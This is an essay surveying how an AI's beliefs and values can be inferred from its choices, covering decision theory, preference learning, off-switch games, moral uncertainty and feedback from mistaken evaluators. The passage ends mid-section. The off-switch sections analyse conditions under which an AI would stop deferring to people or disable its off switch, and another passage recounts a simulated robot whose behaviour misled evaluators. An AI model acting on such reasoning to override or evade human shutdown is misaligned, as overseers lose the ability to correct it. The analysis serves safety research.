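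The same is true of any agent that maximizes expected utility. Suppose its credences are p and its utility function is u, and an act f leads to the outcome f(s) in state s. The expected utility of the act is the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over all the states. Now take any other probability function q that is positive wherever p is. In every state,

p(s) × u(f(s)) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(f(s)).

An agent with credences q, whose utility in each state is p(s) / q(s) times the original agent's, therefore gives each act the same expected utility as the original agent does and makes all the same choices. Watching them learn doesn't tell them apart either, because when new evidence rules out some states, prior credence times utility is still the same for both agents in every state that remains.

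In the hospital example, a program with a 10% credence in a heart attack might treat missing one as 5 times as bad as a needless admission. A program with a 1% credence that treated missing one as 55 times as bad would make the same decision. If both programs interpreted test results the same way, they would also agree after every test.

Savage's conditions don't exclude this. They require an agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, and the wife does, since she always prefers more money to less. The conditions guarantee that some description with state-independent utility fits her choices, but not that the description is true. Tsakas quotes a letter in which Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he would put up with it until someone found a better approach.

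*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that the problem also affects Ramsey's method. Ramsey inferred that a person has a credence of 1/2 in an event if they are indifferent between winning the better of two prizes when it happens and winning it when it doesn't. But a credence of 1/3 fits equally well if prizes are worth half as much to the person when the event doesn't happen, because 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × 1/2. Ramsey also required that the person not care about the event itself, but this assumes part of what the observer is trying to find out.

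Baccelli gives an example with two currencies, based on a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a trade deal passes and two dollars if it fails. A trader is indifferent between receiving $1 if the deal passes and $1 if it fails. An observer who counts in dollars concludes that the trader's credence in the deal passing is 1/2. An observer who counts in euros sees that the trader values €1 if the deal fails twice as much as €1 if it passes, and concludes that the trader thinks failure is twice as likely, which makes the credence 1/3. Each observer assumes that their own currency is worth the same whether the deal passes or fails, and nothing the trader does can show which of them is right.

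### Rotating probability into value

Savage kept an agent's acts separate from the states of the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, drawing on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, developed a theory that treats the agent's own actions as events, like rain. Every event has a probability and a value, which is the expected utility if it happens. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, note that Jeffrey's theorem doesn't guarantee a unique probability function.

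To see why, we can draw each event as an arrow from the origin to the point (P, Q), where P is the event's probability and Q is its probability times its value. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows, because both P and Q add. An event's value is Q / P, the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes.

Now rotate the whole picture anticlockwise by an angle θ. Each arrow gets new lengths:

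P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

As long as every arrow still points to the right, the order of the slopes stays the same, and so do the agent's preferences. But this change, called the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, makes each new probability a mixture of the old probability and the old value.

Suppose a traveller has to go left or right and considers two possible worlds equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a village (0.5). Jeffrey's theory also gives probabilities to actions, so let each path have a probability of one half in either world. The table shows the effect of rotating the picture by 30 degrees and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

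| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 25% | 1.00 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left World, go right | 25% | −1.00 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right World, go left | 25% | −0.50 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right World, go right | 25% | 0.50 | 18% | 1.51 |
| Go left (either world) | 50% | 0.25 | 43% | 0.97 |
| Go right (either world) | 50% | −0.25 | 57% | 0.29 |

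Before the rotation, the traveller's choice of path is not evidence about which world the traveller is in. Afterwards, going left is evidence for Right World, where left is the wrong choice. Given that the traveller goes left, the probability of Right World is about 75%. Going left is still best because the difference in value between the two paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World, but only from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World.

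Savage's theory rules out the second description by assuming that the probability of a state doesn't depend on what the agent does. Savage didn't derive this assumption from choices. The rotation is also limited, because probabilities can't be negative. Rotating this picture by more than 45 degrees would give "Left World, go left" a negative probability. If an agent's values have no upper or lower limit, its arrows come arbitrarily close to vertical in both directions, so no rotation is possible and the probabilities are unique.

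### Ways around the problem

One solution is to treat belief as basic and ask the agent for its credences. Baccelli cites Robert Nau, who argues that true probabilities make sense only if we accept people's unsupported reports of them. An observer can also ask a language model for its probabilities, but in the tests described earlier, a model's decisions often depended on information missing from its stated probability.

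Another solution, which goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961, is to study events that the agent can influence. Suppose a student can take a test carefully or carelessly, at no cost to herself either way. Her credence in passing is 0.8 if she is careful and 0.5 if she is careless. She will be careful if she has bet on passing and careless if she has bet on failing. An observer who wants to redescribe her can multiply her utilities by a if she passes and by b if she fails, and must then divide her credences by the same numbers. The new credences have to add up to 1 in both cases:

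0.8/a + 0.2/b = 1

0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, which is the original description. If the student couldn't influence the result, there would be only one equation, with infinitely many solutions. Baccelli proves that the method works in general if the agent can bring about as many independent patterns of probability as there are states. But the method applies only to events under the agent's control, so it can't reveal what an AI thinks about next year's earthquakes.

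The observer can also study agents that don't maximize expected utility. An agent that has a credal set and follows the worst-case rule evaluates each bet with the most pessimistic credence in the set. It therefore uses different credences for different bets, as in the student's case, though this agent doesn't influence the events it bets on. In Mononen's example, someone whose credences in being injured range from 0 to 1 buys health insurance until she would be equally well off injured or healthy. Her purchase reveals how much money she would need when injured to be as well off as she would be with a given sum when healthy. The observer was missing this comparison between states. Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

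Baccelli agrees that the problem is less severe outside expected utility, but doesn't think this is enough to identify beliefs from choices. The solutions that use influence or credal sets assume that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which bet the agent took, and choices can't confirm that. A credal set recovered from choices may also reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs. And if an agent maximizes expected utility and can't influence the events, its choices still don't identify its credences. The beliefs of an AI that perfectly met the usual standard of rationality would therefore be harder to infer from its choices than those of an AI that departed from it.

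Tsakas keeps expected utility and looks for better bets. Suppose the paralysed man joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise receives a placebo. If he recovers, his wife doesn't care which he received, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. The observer can therefore offer her bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers, and find out how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug in that case. Bets that pay only if he stays paralysed do the same for the other case. Say the answers are 80% and 40%. If she accepts that the overall chance was 50%, her credence r in his recovery must satisfy

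0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is 25%. By Bayes' rule, her credence in his recovery if he received the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10%. This is also what she would have believed without the trial.

The method replaces the implausible assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers with the more plausible one that she doesn't care which treatment he had. It also assumes that she believes the 50% she was told. The observer still can't infer these assumptions from her choices, but can look for a side event that makes them reasonable.

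Another approach is to choose a prize whose value doesn't depend on the outcome of the bet. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that money is a poor prize for a bet on hyperinflation, because it will buy little if hyperinflation happens. He suggests imagining that a happy planet appears somewhere far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. Someone who is indifferent between the planet appearing if hyperinflation happens and the planet appearing with a 10% chance has a 10% credence in hyperinflation. Nobody can offer this bet, but people can use it to think about what they believe.

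Even with good assumptions, choices may contain little information about beliefs and values separately. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) develops a statistical method for studying decisions under uncertainty and applies it to language models. Although the method fixes the scale of utility in advance, the choices can still reveal the options' expected utilities precisely while leaving credences and utilities uncertain, because a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other.

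### Is belief only what explains choices?

Someone who defines belief by how an agent is disposed to choose, much as David Lewis did, could adopt, as a convention, the description in which an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. They could then say that there is nothing more to discover about what the agent believes.

Meacham and Weisberg reject this kind of definition. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes replaces his credences and utilities with those of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. Savage's theorem would still assign him his old credences, which he no longer has.

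People who define belief by preference won't accept the Holmes example, because on their view his beliefs can't change while all his preferences stay the same. A better argument is that beliefs are connected to much more than preference. They come from perception and memory, and they cause fear and anger. Emotions can also stop a belief from affecting what someone does. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. An observer who judged only by their choices might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous.

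Meacham and Weisberg would rather treat credence as a theoretical notion that psychologists have to investigate using all the evidence they can find. For an AI, that evidence can include its internal activity and how it responds to new information, as well as its choices.

### What an AI's behaviour can rule out

Choices can still narrow down what an AI believes if the observer already knows something about its values. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out by how much in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI uses a model of what causes what to maximize expected utility, and that observers can see the utility it is maximizing. They also assume that the AI has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers have watched it. The observers want to predict what it will do in a new environment.

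In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's recovery also depends on blood pressure. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. Across all patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

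Observers can't predict whether the AI will choose A or B. The patients whose blood pressure was already good may differ in other ways from those who need the drug, and nobody has seen how the second group responds once their blood pressure improves. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit everything observed so far, and the AI could believe either. In one, A would work for 20% of patients on the drug and B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%.

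They can still calculate limits. The drug changes nothing for the 40% whose blood pressure was already good, so B works for at least 40% of all patients and A for at least 20%. The other 60% could respond in any way to either treatment. The AI must therefore believe that B's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 higher than A's.

The limits are tighter if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 90% of patients originally had good blood pressure, and A worked for 40% of them and B for 80%. B would then work for at least 72% of all patients. A would work for at most 46%, even if it worked for everyone in the remaining 10%, so observers could be sure that the AI would choose B.

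How much behaviour reveals depends on the question:

- If observers know only that something about the new environment has changed, but not how, they can't rule out any decision.
- If they want to know how much harm the AI thinks it causes, they can calculate a range. B harms a patient who would have recovered with A but doesn't with B. In the original environment, this can't happen to patients with good blood pressure, because B works for all of them. The other patients for whom A works make up 20% of the total, so the AI could believe that B harms anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients.
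- If they want to know whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group, they learn almost nothing. Any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing that it is perfectly fair, and it is also consistent with the AI believing that it is very unfair.

All of this assumes observers know the AI's utility function. If training has given the AI a different goal and observers know nothing about how it relates to the intended one, the limits disappear. If they know that the two goals usually agree, some information remains. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with the official test at least 90% of the time when that test finds a patient healthy. The range for the difference between B and A then widens to between −64 and 82 points. People can use these limits to check an AI whose goal they already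 understand, but not to determine whether a strange decision came from a strange belief or a strange goal.

### Probability as a measure of caring

If choices can't separate beliefs from values, perhaps the two aren't fully separate. Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four things that the probability of a possible world might mean:

- One world is real, and the probability is how strongly the agent believes it is this one.
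- All possible worlds are real, and the probability is how strongly the agent believes it is in this one.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the probability is how real this one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the probability is how much the agent cares about this one.

The caring view fits the mathematics because a world's weight only multiplies the utilities in that world in the expected utility formula. A person can care more about a world without wanting it to be real. Someone who gives rainy worlds more weight than dry ones would rather receive a dollar in a rainy world than in a dry one, but she needn't hope for rain.

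Wei Dai leans toward this view because of the problem of the prior. Before an agent has seen any evidence, its weights should express complete ignorance, but any set of weights contains some information. Even the universal prior depends on the choice of programming language. This arbitrariness needs an explanation if the weights are beliefs, but it may be less of a problem if they express what the agent cares about, since we allow people to have different values. Dai admits that this might only move a hard problem from the theory of belief to the theory of value.

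A commenter on Wei Dai's essay objected that an atheist and a creationist would then differ only in taste. He asked why, if nobody's starting weights are wrong, people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Wei Dai replied that people don't choose what they care about in this way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests they already care more about simple and orderly worlds. The commenter answered that wishing had failed whenever he tried it, and he took this as evidence about the world he was in.

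Wei Dai's reply explains why few people have wishful priors, but not what would be wrong with having one. This is the main problem with the caring view. Matolcsi gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. That person seems to be making a mistake, not expressing a preference like one for chocolate over vanilla ice cream. On the caring view, they are making a mistake if they share our starting weights and have updated them badly. But if they started with a prior in which Bigfoot is likely to be next door, they only care about different worlds than we do.

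Matolcsi also finds it hard to say exactly what the mistake is. He can't appeal to the universal prior without choosing a programming language, and in some languages a world with Bigfoot next door has a very short description. His solution is to keep probabilities for everyday questions such as rain and hyperinflation, where the bet on a distant happy planet makes sense. The bet doesn't make sense for the probability that we live in a computer simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. For questions like that, he refuses to give a probability and asks what decision depends on the answer.

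## How does probability enter when an AI must learn what people value?

In the hospital example, designers could ask doctors how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a needless admission. But a general-purpose assistant encounters too many situations for anyone to write down its user's utility function in advance. One approach is to treat that function as an unknown fact, like tomorrow's weather. The AI assigns a credence to each of several candidate utility functions and updates these credences when it sees what the user chooses.

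Suppose an assistant that books hotels for Alice has a credence of 0.3 that she cares most about quiet and 0.7 that she cares most about a central location. It offers her one hotel of each kind, and she picks the quiet one. The assistant assumes that she picks the hotel she would like better 80% of the time. Her choice therefore had a probability of 0.8 if she cares most about quiet and 0.2 if she doesn't, and Bayes' rule gives

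0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

If she picks the central hotel next time, the credence falls back to 0.3. If the assistant had assumed that she never errs, it would have been certain after her first choice that she wanted quiet, and it could not have explained her second.

A fixed 80% is crude, because people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Researchers often assume instead that a person picks the better of two options with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/β)), where d is how much better it is and β measures how erratic the person is. If β is 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

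### Why an uncertain AI has a reason to ask

An AI that is sure of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how uncertainty about values can remove this reason. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know her utility function. Researchers call games of this kind assistance games.

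Suppose the robot assigns credence 0.6 to the action being worth +1 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −1, and that being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she knows whether the action is good or bad, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so leaving the off switch alone and letting her decide has a higher expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

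This holds even for a confident robot. If its credence that the action is good is 0.99, acting has an expected value of 0.98 and deferring has one of 0.99. Only a robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring. The reasoning is much the same as for free information, which can't lower the expected utility of an agent with precise credences. The benefit of deferring depends on her decision being connected to her values. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1.

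The argument also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and loses nothing by waiting. If asking reduced expected utility by more than 0.4 in the example, because she was asleep or the matter was urgent, the robot should act without asking. Her decision must also be its only source of information about her values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of other sources as a further condition on deference, besides a well-calibrated model of the person.

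### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring now yields

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e,

which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot's credence that the action is good is p, and p is above one half, deferring yields p − e and acting yields 2p − 1. The robot should therefore defer only if e is less than 1 − p, which means that the person must be less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

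People would sometimes want an AI to act without letting a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions trading shares in milliseconds, which is too fast for any person to judge.

But an assistant that is confident in its plan stops deferring to a human who makes even rare mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. Asking a user who never errs raises this to 40.5, since there is a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel and turn it down. But her answer could be misleading if she mishears the question or says yes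 to be polite. Because asking gains at most 0.5, the assistant does better by booking without asking if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would still have no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers gives up the option of ignoring what it hears. Neth also notes that an agent with a credal set sometimes prefers to avoid information.

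Neth's main objection is that an AI's prior over people's values may be as hard to specify as the values themselves. The off switch was meant to protect people from an AI whose designers had specified the wrong values. But if people sometimes err, whether the AI defers to them depends on this prior. An AI with a strange prior could be nearly certain that people want the sky turned permanently orange, and treat their objections as mistakes.

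Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The AI should therefore be calibrated about values, but that is hard to test. A forecaster can compare a 70% chance of rain with whether it rained, but a credence about what Alice really wants can be compared only with her later choices and statements, which may also be mistaken.

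### When a person's values conflict

So far we have assumed that the person has a single utility function, so she can rank any two options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that this assumption is false and makes AI less safe. A person has incomplete preferences if there are two options where she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

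Suppose a patient cares about both length of life and comfort. One treatment scores 8 for length and 2 for comfort, and another scores 3 and 6. When she has to choose, she might give length a weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on her mood, and comfort the remainder. The first treatment wins whenever the weight on length is above about 0.44, so if every weight in that range is equally likely, she picks it about half the time. An AI that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she chooses carelessly, even though she would never pick a treatment that was worse in both respects.

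Companies usually collect data for training language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices make a rational person with conflicting values look erratic. They also prove that a robot that is certain of a person's values never defers to that person if they look erratic. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of a person's utility function never deferred.

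One proposal is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to learn several utility functions for each person. This set of functions represents a person's values in the way a credal set represents beliefs. The robot treats one option as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. If the person is rational, deferring to them is then never worse than acting at once or doing nothing.

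This supports allowing "I can't compare them" as an answer, but it doesn't show that an AI without incomplete preferences is unsafe. A robot that is uncertain about the patient's values may still defer to her even if it thinks she chooses erratically, just as the robot in the first example does if she errs less than 40% of the time. "Never worse" is also a weaker guarantee than "best". When different options are better on different values, the robot can't decide between them, which is often true of an agent with a credal set.

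Benavoli and colleagues also want shutdown commands to take priority over everything else. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying is worth 100 and each finished task is worth 1, an AI with 101 tasks left does better by disobeying. Their AI therefore compares options first by whether they obey the command, and considers usefulness only to break ties. A strict priority like this suits a clear command better than a vague principle. An AI that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

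Elliott Thornley instead proposes giving the AI itself incomplete preferences. It would have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, and so no reason to resist being switched off. As *The Veto Variable* notes, this wouldn't require the AI to be uncertain about its goal.

### Utilities without a common unit

When an AI must act without asking, it has to average over the candidate utility functions, and the result depends on the units used for each function. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in U1 and 0.1 in U2, and must choose between two options.

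| Option | Utility by U1 | Utility by U2 | Expected utility | Expected utility if U2 is multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Option A ranks higher at first, but multiplying U2 by ten makes B rank higher. Both versions of U2 represent the same preferences, so the person's choices cannot show which one is right.

The noisy choice rule treats a person who chooses more consistently as having more at stake. This supplies a unit of utility only if she would be equally erratic whichever utility function she had. A well-informed person's answer doesn't need such a unit, because it depends only on whether the action is better or worse than doing nothing by her actual utility function.

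Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral uncertainty, when someone divides their credence between moral theories such as utilitarianism and a theory based on duties. One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. This needs no common unit, but it ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that it can also recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

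Suppose an agent divides its credence equally between two theories, and new evidence is about to favour one or the other with equal probability. The agent will then have an option that gains 1 according to the favoured theory and loses 10 according to the other. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent takes the option whichever theory is favoured. Before the evidence arrives, this plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 according to either theory, so the agent would do better to refuse the option in both cases.

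The Borda rule uses only each theory's ranking of the options. An option gets a point for each option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by the credence in that theory. For example, if a theory with credence 0.6 ranks A above B and a theory with credence 0.4 ranks B above A, then A wins by 0.6 points to 0.4. Adding an option C, which the first theory ranks last and the second ranks between B and A, makes B the winner. A then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C gets only 0.4.

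Some theories measure how much better one option is than another, as well as ranking them. For such theories with no common unit, the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) argues against the Borda rule and, in the chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, defends variance voting. This method rescales each theory's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. In the example with U1 and U2, option A then wins whatever the original units. But if the rescaling uses only the options in the current decision and there are just two, the theory with more credence always wins, which brings back the problem with My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson's objection also applies to the Borda rule and variance normalization.

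*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) adapts variance voting for an AI that makes many decisions, by averaging the variance over the situations it can meet. Suppose the choice between A and B is one of 100 equally common decisions, each with two options. By U1 the options always differ by 1, while by U2 the options in the other 99 decisions are equally good. After rescaling, B beats A by 2.0 to 1.8, because U2's influence is now concentrated on the one decision that matters by its standard. The drawback is that the result depends on which situations go into the average, so A would win if there were only ten decisions in total.

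They also tried giving each theory an equal budget of votes, which a separate program spends on its behalf over a series of decisions. This method also needs no common unit, but it gives a theory no more influence when more is at stake according to that theory. It also can never choose a compromise that is no theory's first choice. Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness can't always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter decides everything.

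The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks every general method has serious flaws, and proposes comparing only theories that share enough principles. For example, if two theories agree about human welfare and differ only about animals, human welfare can serve as the unit. This looks promising for an AI that serves one person, because the candidate utility functions may agree on something, such as the value of an hour of her time. But that agreement is an assumption about her values, and her choices can't confirm it, just as they can't settle whether to count in dollars or euros.

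### Bad at winning or good at losing?

The assistant assumed that Alice picks the better hotel 80% of the time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the assistant can't learn that figure from her behaviour alone. An observer can't separate even a perfectly coherent agent's beliefs from its values by watching its choices, and here the observer also doesn't know how rational the person is.

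"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns it into actions, with all her biases and mistakes. It supposes that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Even then, for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour.

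Take a man who loses at chess every week. All of these descriptions fit every move he will ever make:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | As a poor chess player does |
| To lose | As a poor chess player does, but with his aim reversed |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | As badly as possible |

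Most people would accept the first description at once because the others seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the others. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in the universal prior.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the man's moves takes 10,000 bits. Any pair of planner and reward that fits must also produce those moves, so it can't be much shorter. A description on which he wants nothing and makes these moves anyway might take 50 bits more than the program. A realistic description must also separate his mistakes from his aims, so it might take 300 bits more than the program. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the description on which he wants nothing would be 2²⁵⁰ times as probable as the realistic one. The second description in the table only reverses two signs in the first,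 so simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

A realistic description needs the extra bits because facts about bias are detailed. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include how much of each price came from bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when someone asks the questions in a different order.

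Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange descriptions are close to the shortest possible, but they argue that the realistic one isn't without proving it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since the realistic description could be the shortest in a contrived one.

They consider several ways to rescue simplicity:

- Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the description on which the man wants nothing, because it runs as fast as any program that reproduces his moves.
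- Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each strange description has one trivial half.
- Requiring the two halves to be equally complex rules out those descriptions, but an AI could use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

An AI therefore needs assumptions about how people choose that don't come from watching them. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The 80% rule is one such assumption. It excludes the absurd descriptions of Alice, but it treats every mistake as random. Suppose someone wants to sleep but looks at her phone in bed every night out of habit. Under the 80% rule, the AI takes this habit as evidence of what she values. Each night quadruples the odds it gives to her preferring her phone to sleep, so after ten nights they have risen about a millionfold.

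### Learning more than behaviour shows

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a later attempt to learn people's biases instead of specifying them in advance. The AI first assumes that a person is roughly rational and makes random errors, then adjusts its model of how the person plans to fit systematic mistakes. They call it a promising first try, but it still relies on the starting assumption to guide what it learns.

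Another option is to look at how a choice was made. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand bets against a man she likes. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want him to win and expect that he will because he seems confident. She makes the same bet either way, but the calculation behind it differs. An observer who could read the calculation could tell which case it was, if they knew which parts represented the cards and which the man's behaviour. Identifying those parts is hard in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

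Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how well motivations and moral outlooks can be inferred from behaviour when researchers know the right answers. They had a small language model play 36 characters in a simulated world. Each character combined one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good". They then trained other programs to identify the characters from their actions. The programs got the motivation right 98–100% of the time but the moral outlook at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character who helped a stranger, for example, might have been kind or might have expected a favour in return.

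Only one model played the characters, and its safety training may have made even the "evil" ones behave well at times. The programs also did worse when other models played the characters. Their success with motivations doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers had labelled thousands of training examples with the correct motivation, and nobody has such labels for what people really want.

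## Whose beliefs should count when people and the AI disagree about the facts?

Even an AI that knows what someone values must decide what to do when that person is wrong about the facts. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a person who values smoking because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and who would not smoke otherwise. He asks whether an AI should help them smoke, but leaves the question open.

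The question arises because people want many things only as a means to something else. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 units to a smoker, and a serious illness would be worth −100 to her. She thinks smoking raises her chance of that illness by 1 percentage point, so by her estimate smoking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it actually raises the chance by 20 points, smoking is worth 10 − 20 = −10 by her own values.

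One answer is that the AI should serve what a person would want if they knew the facts. This is clearly right in some cases. De Font-Reaulx describes a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf because he thinks it contains tuna. An assistant that ordered him more anchovies would not be helping him.

The other answer is that the AI should serve the choice she actually makes. It is her body, and an AI that acts on what she "would" want can overrule anything she says by claiming to know better. The AI could be wrong about the facts, or it could mistake a value for a false belief. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a smoker who prefers to continue even though stopping would be better for him on the whole. Someone who knows about the 20 points and gets pleasure worth 30 from smoking makes the same purchases as the woman who believes the figure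 is 1. If an AI hid the cigarettes from both, it would correct the woman's mistake but replace the other person's values with its own.

Telling people the facts avoids much of this conflict, and researchers have begun to build robots that do this. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are, compares this with its own map, and mentions the mistakes that affect the person's task. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until the belief hinders the person. In one example, a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

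These robots know what the person is trying to do. The smoker's false belief is an obstacle if her aim is to stay healthy but not if it is to smoke, so we can't apply the robot's rule until someone decides which aim counts. Still, telling her about the 20 points takes little effort and leaves the choice with her. If she then stops smoking, her old choice depended on the mistake. An AI has a better case for acting first when there is no time to explain, for example if she is about to drink bleach that she thinks is water.

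### The doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities

According to Drèze, people often claim that a medical decision should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities. Suppose a patient values a cure at 100, living with the condition at 60 and dying in surgery at 0. The patient thinks the operation has a 50% chance of success, which gives it an expected value of 50, so the patient would refuse it. The surgeon puts the chance at 80%. Under this rule, the operation has an expected value of 80 and the patient should have it.

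The maxim follows the patient's informed preference on matters of fact but leaves the patient's values unchanged. It makes sense only when the doctor, or any other expert, is the better judge of the facts. It also requires knowing the patient's utilities separately from their beliefs, because if the patient values life with the condition at 90, the maxim would support their refusal.

Drèze's earlier method for separating credences from utilities relied on events that a person can influence, and he adds another source of evidence to it. In his example, a sailor wants to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The crossing could be calm, cause minor damage or break the mast. The sailor can take on a crew, which makes a broken mast less likely, and can wait for tomorrow's forecast. The weather office supplies the probability of each possible forecast. Together, the crew and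 the forecast are enough to determine the sailor's credences and utilities for all three outcomes, though neither is enough alone. Drèze concedes that most situations are unlikely to provide so much variation.

### Feedback on things that didn't happen

People's false beliefs also distort what an AI learns from their ratings. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed happened, so that these approvals count in favour of grasping the ball.

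Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, properties of the AI's behaviour that she cares about. Each feature has a strength, a number measuring how much of it is present. Her rating is the sum of the strengths she perceives, each multiplied by how much she values that feature. A belief model specifies the features, their real strengths in anything the AI might do, and the strengths she perceives in what she is shown.

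In their first example, an AI wants to write stories for a particular child, who rates four of them:

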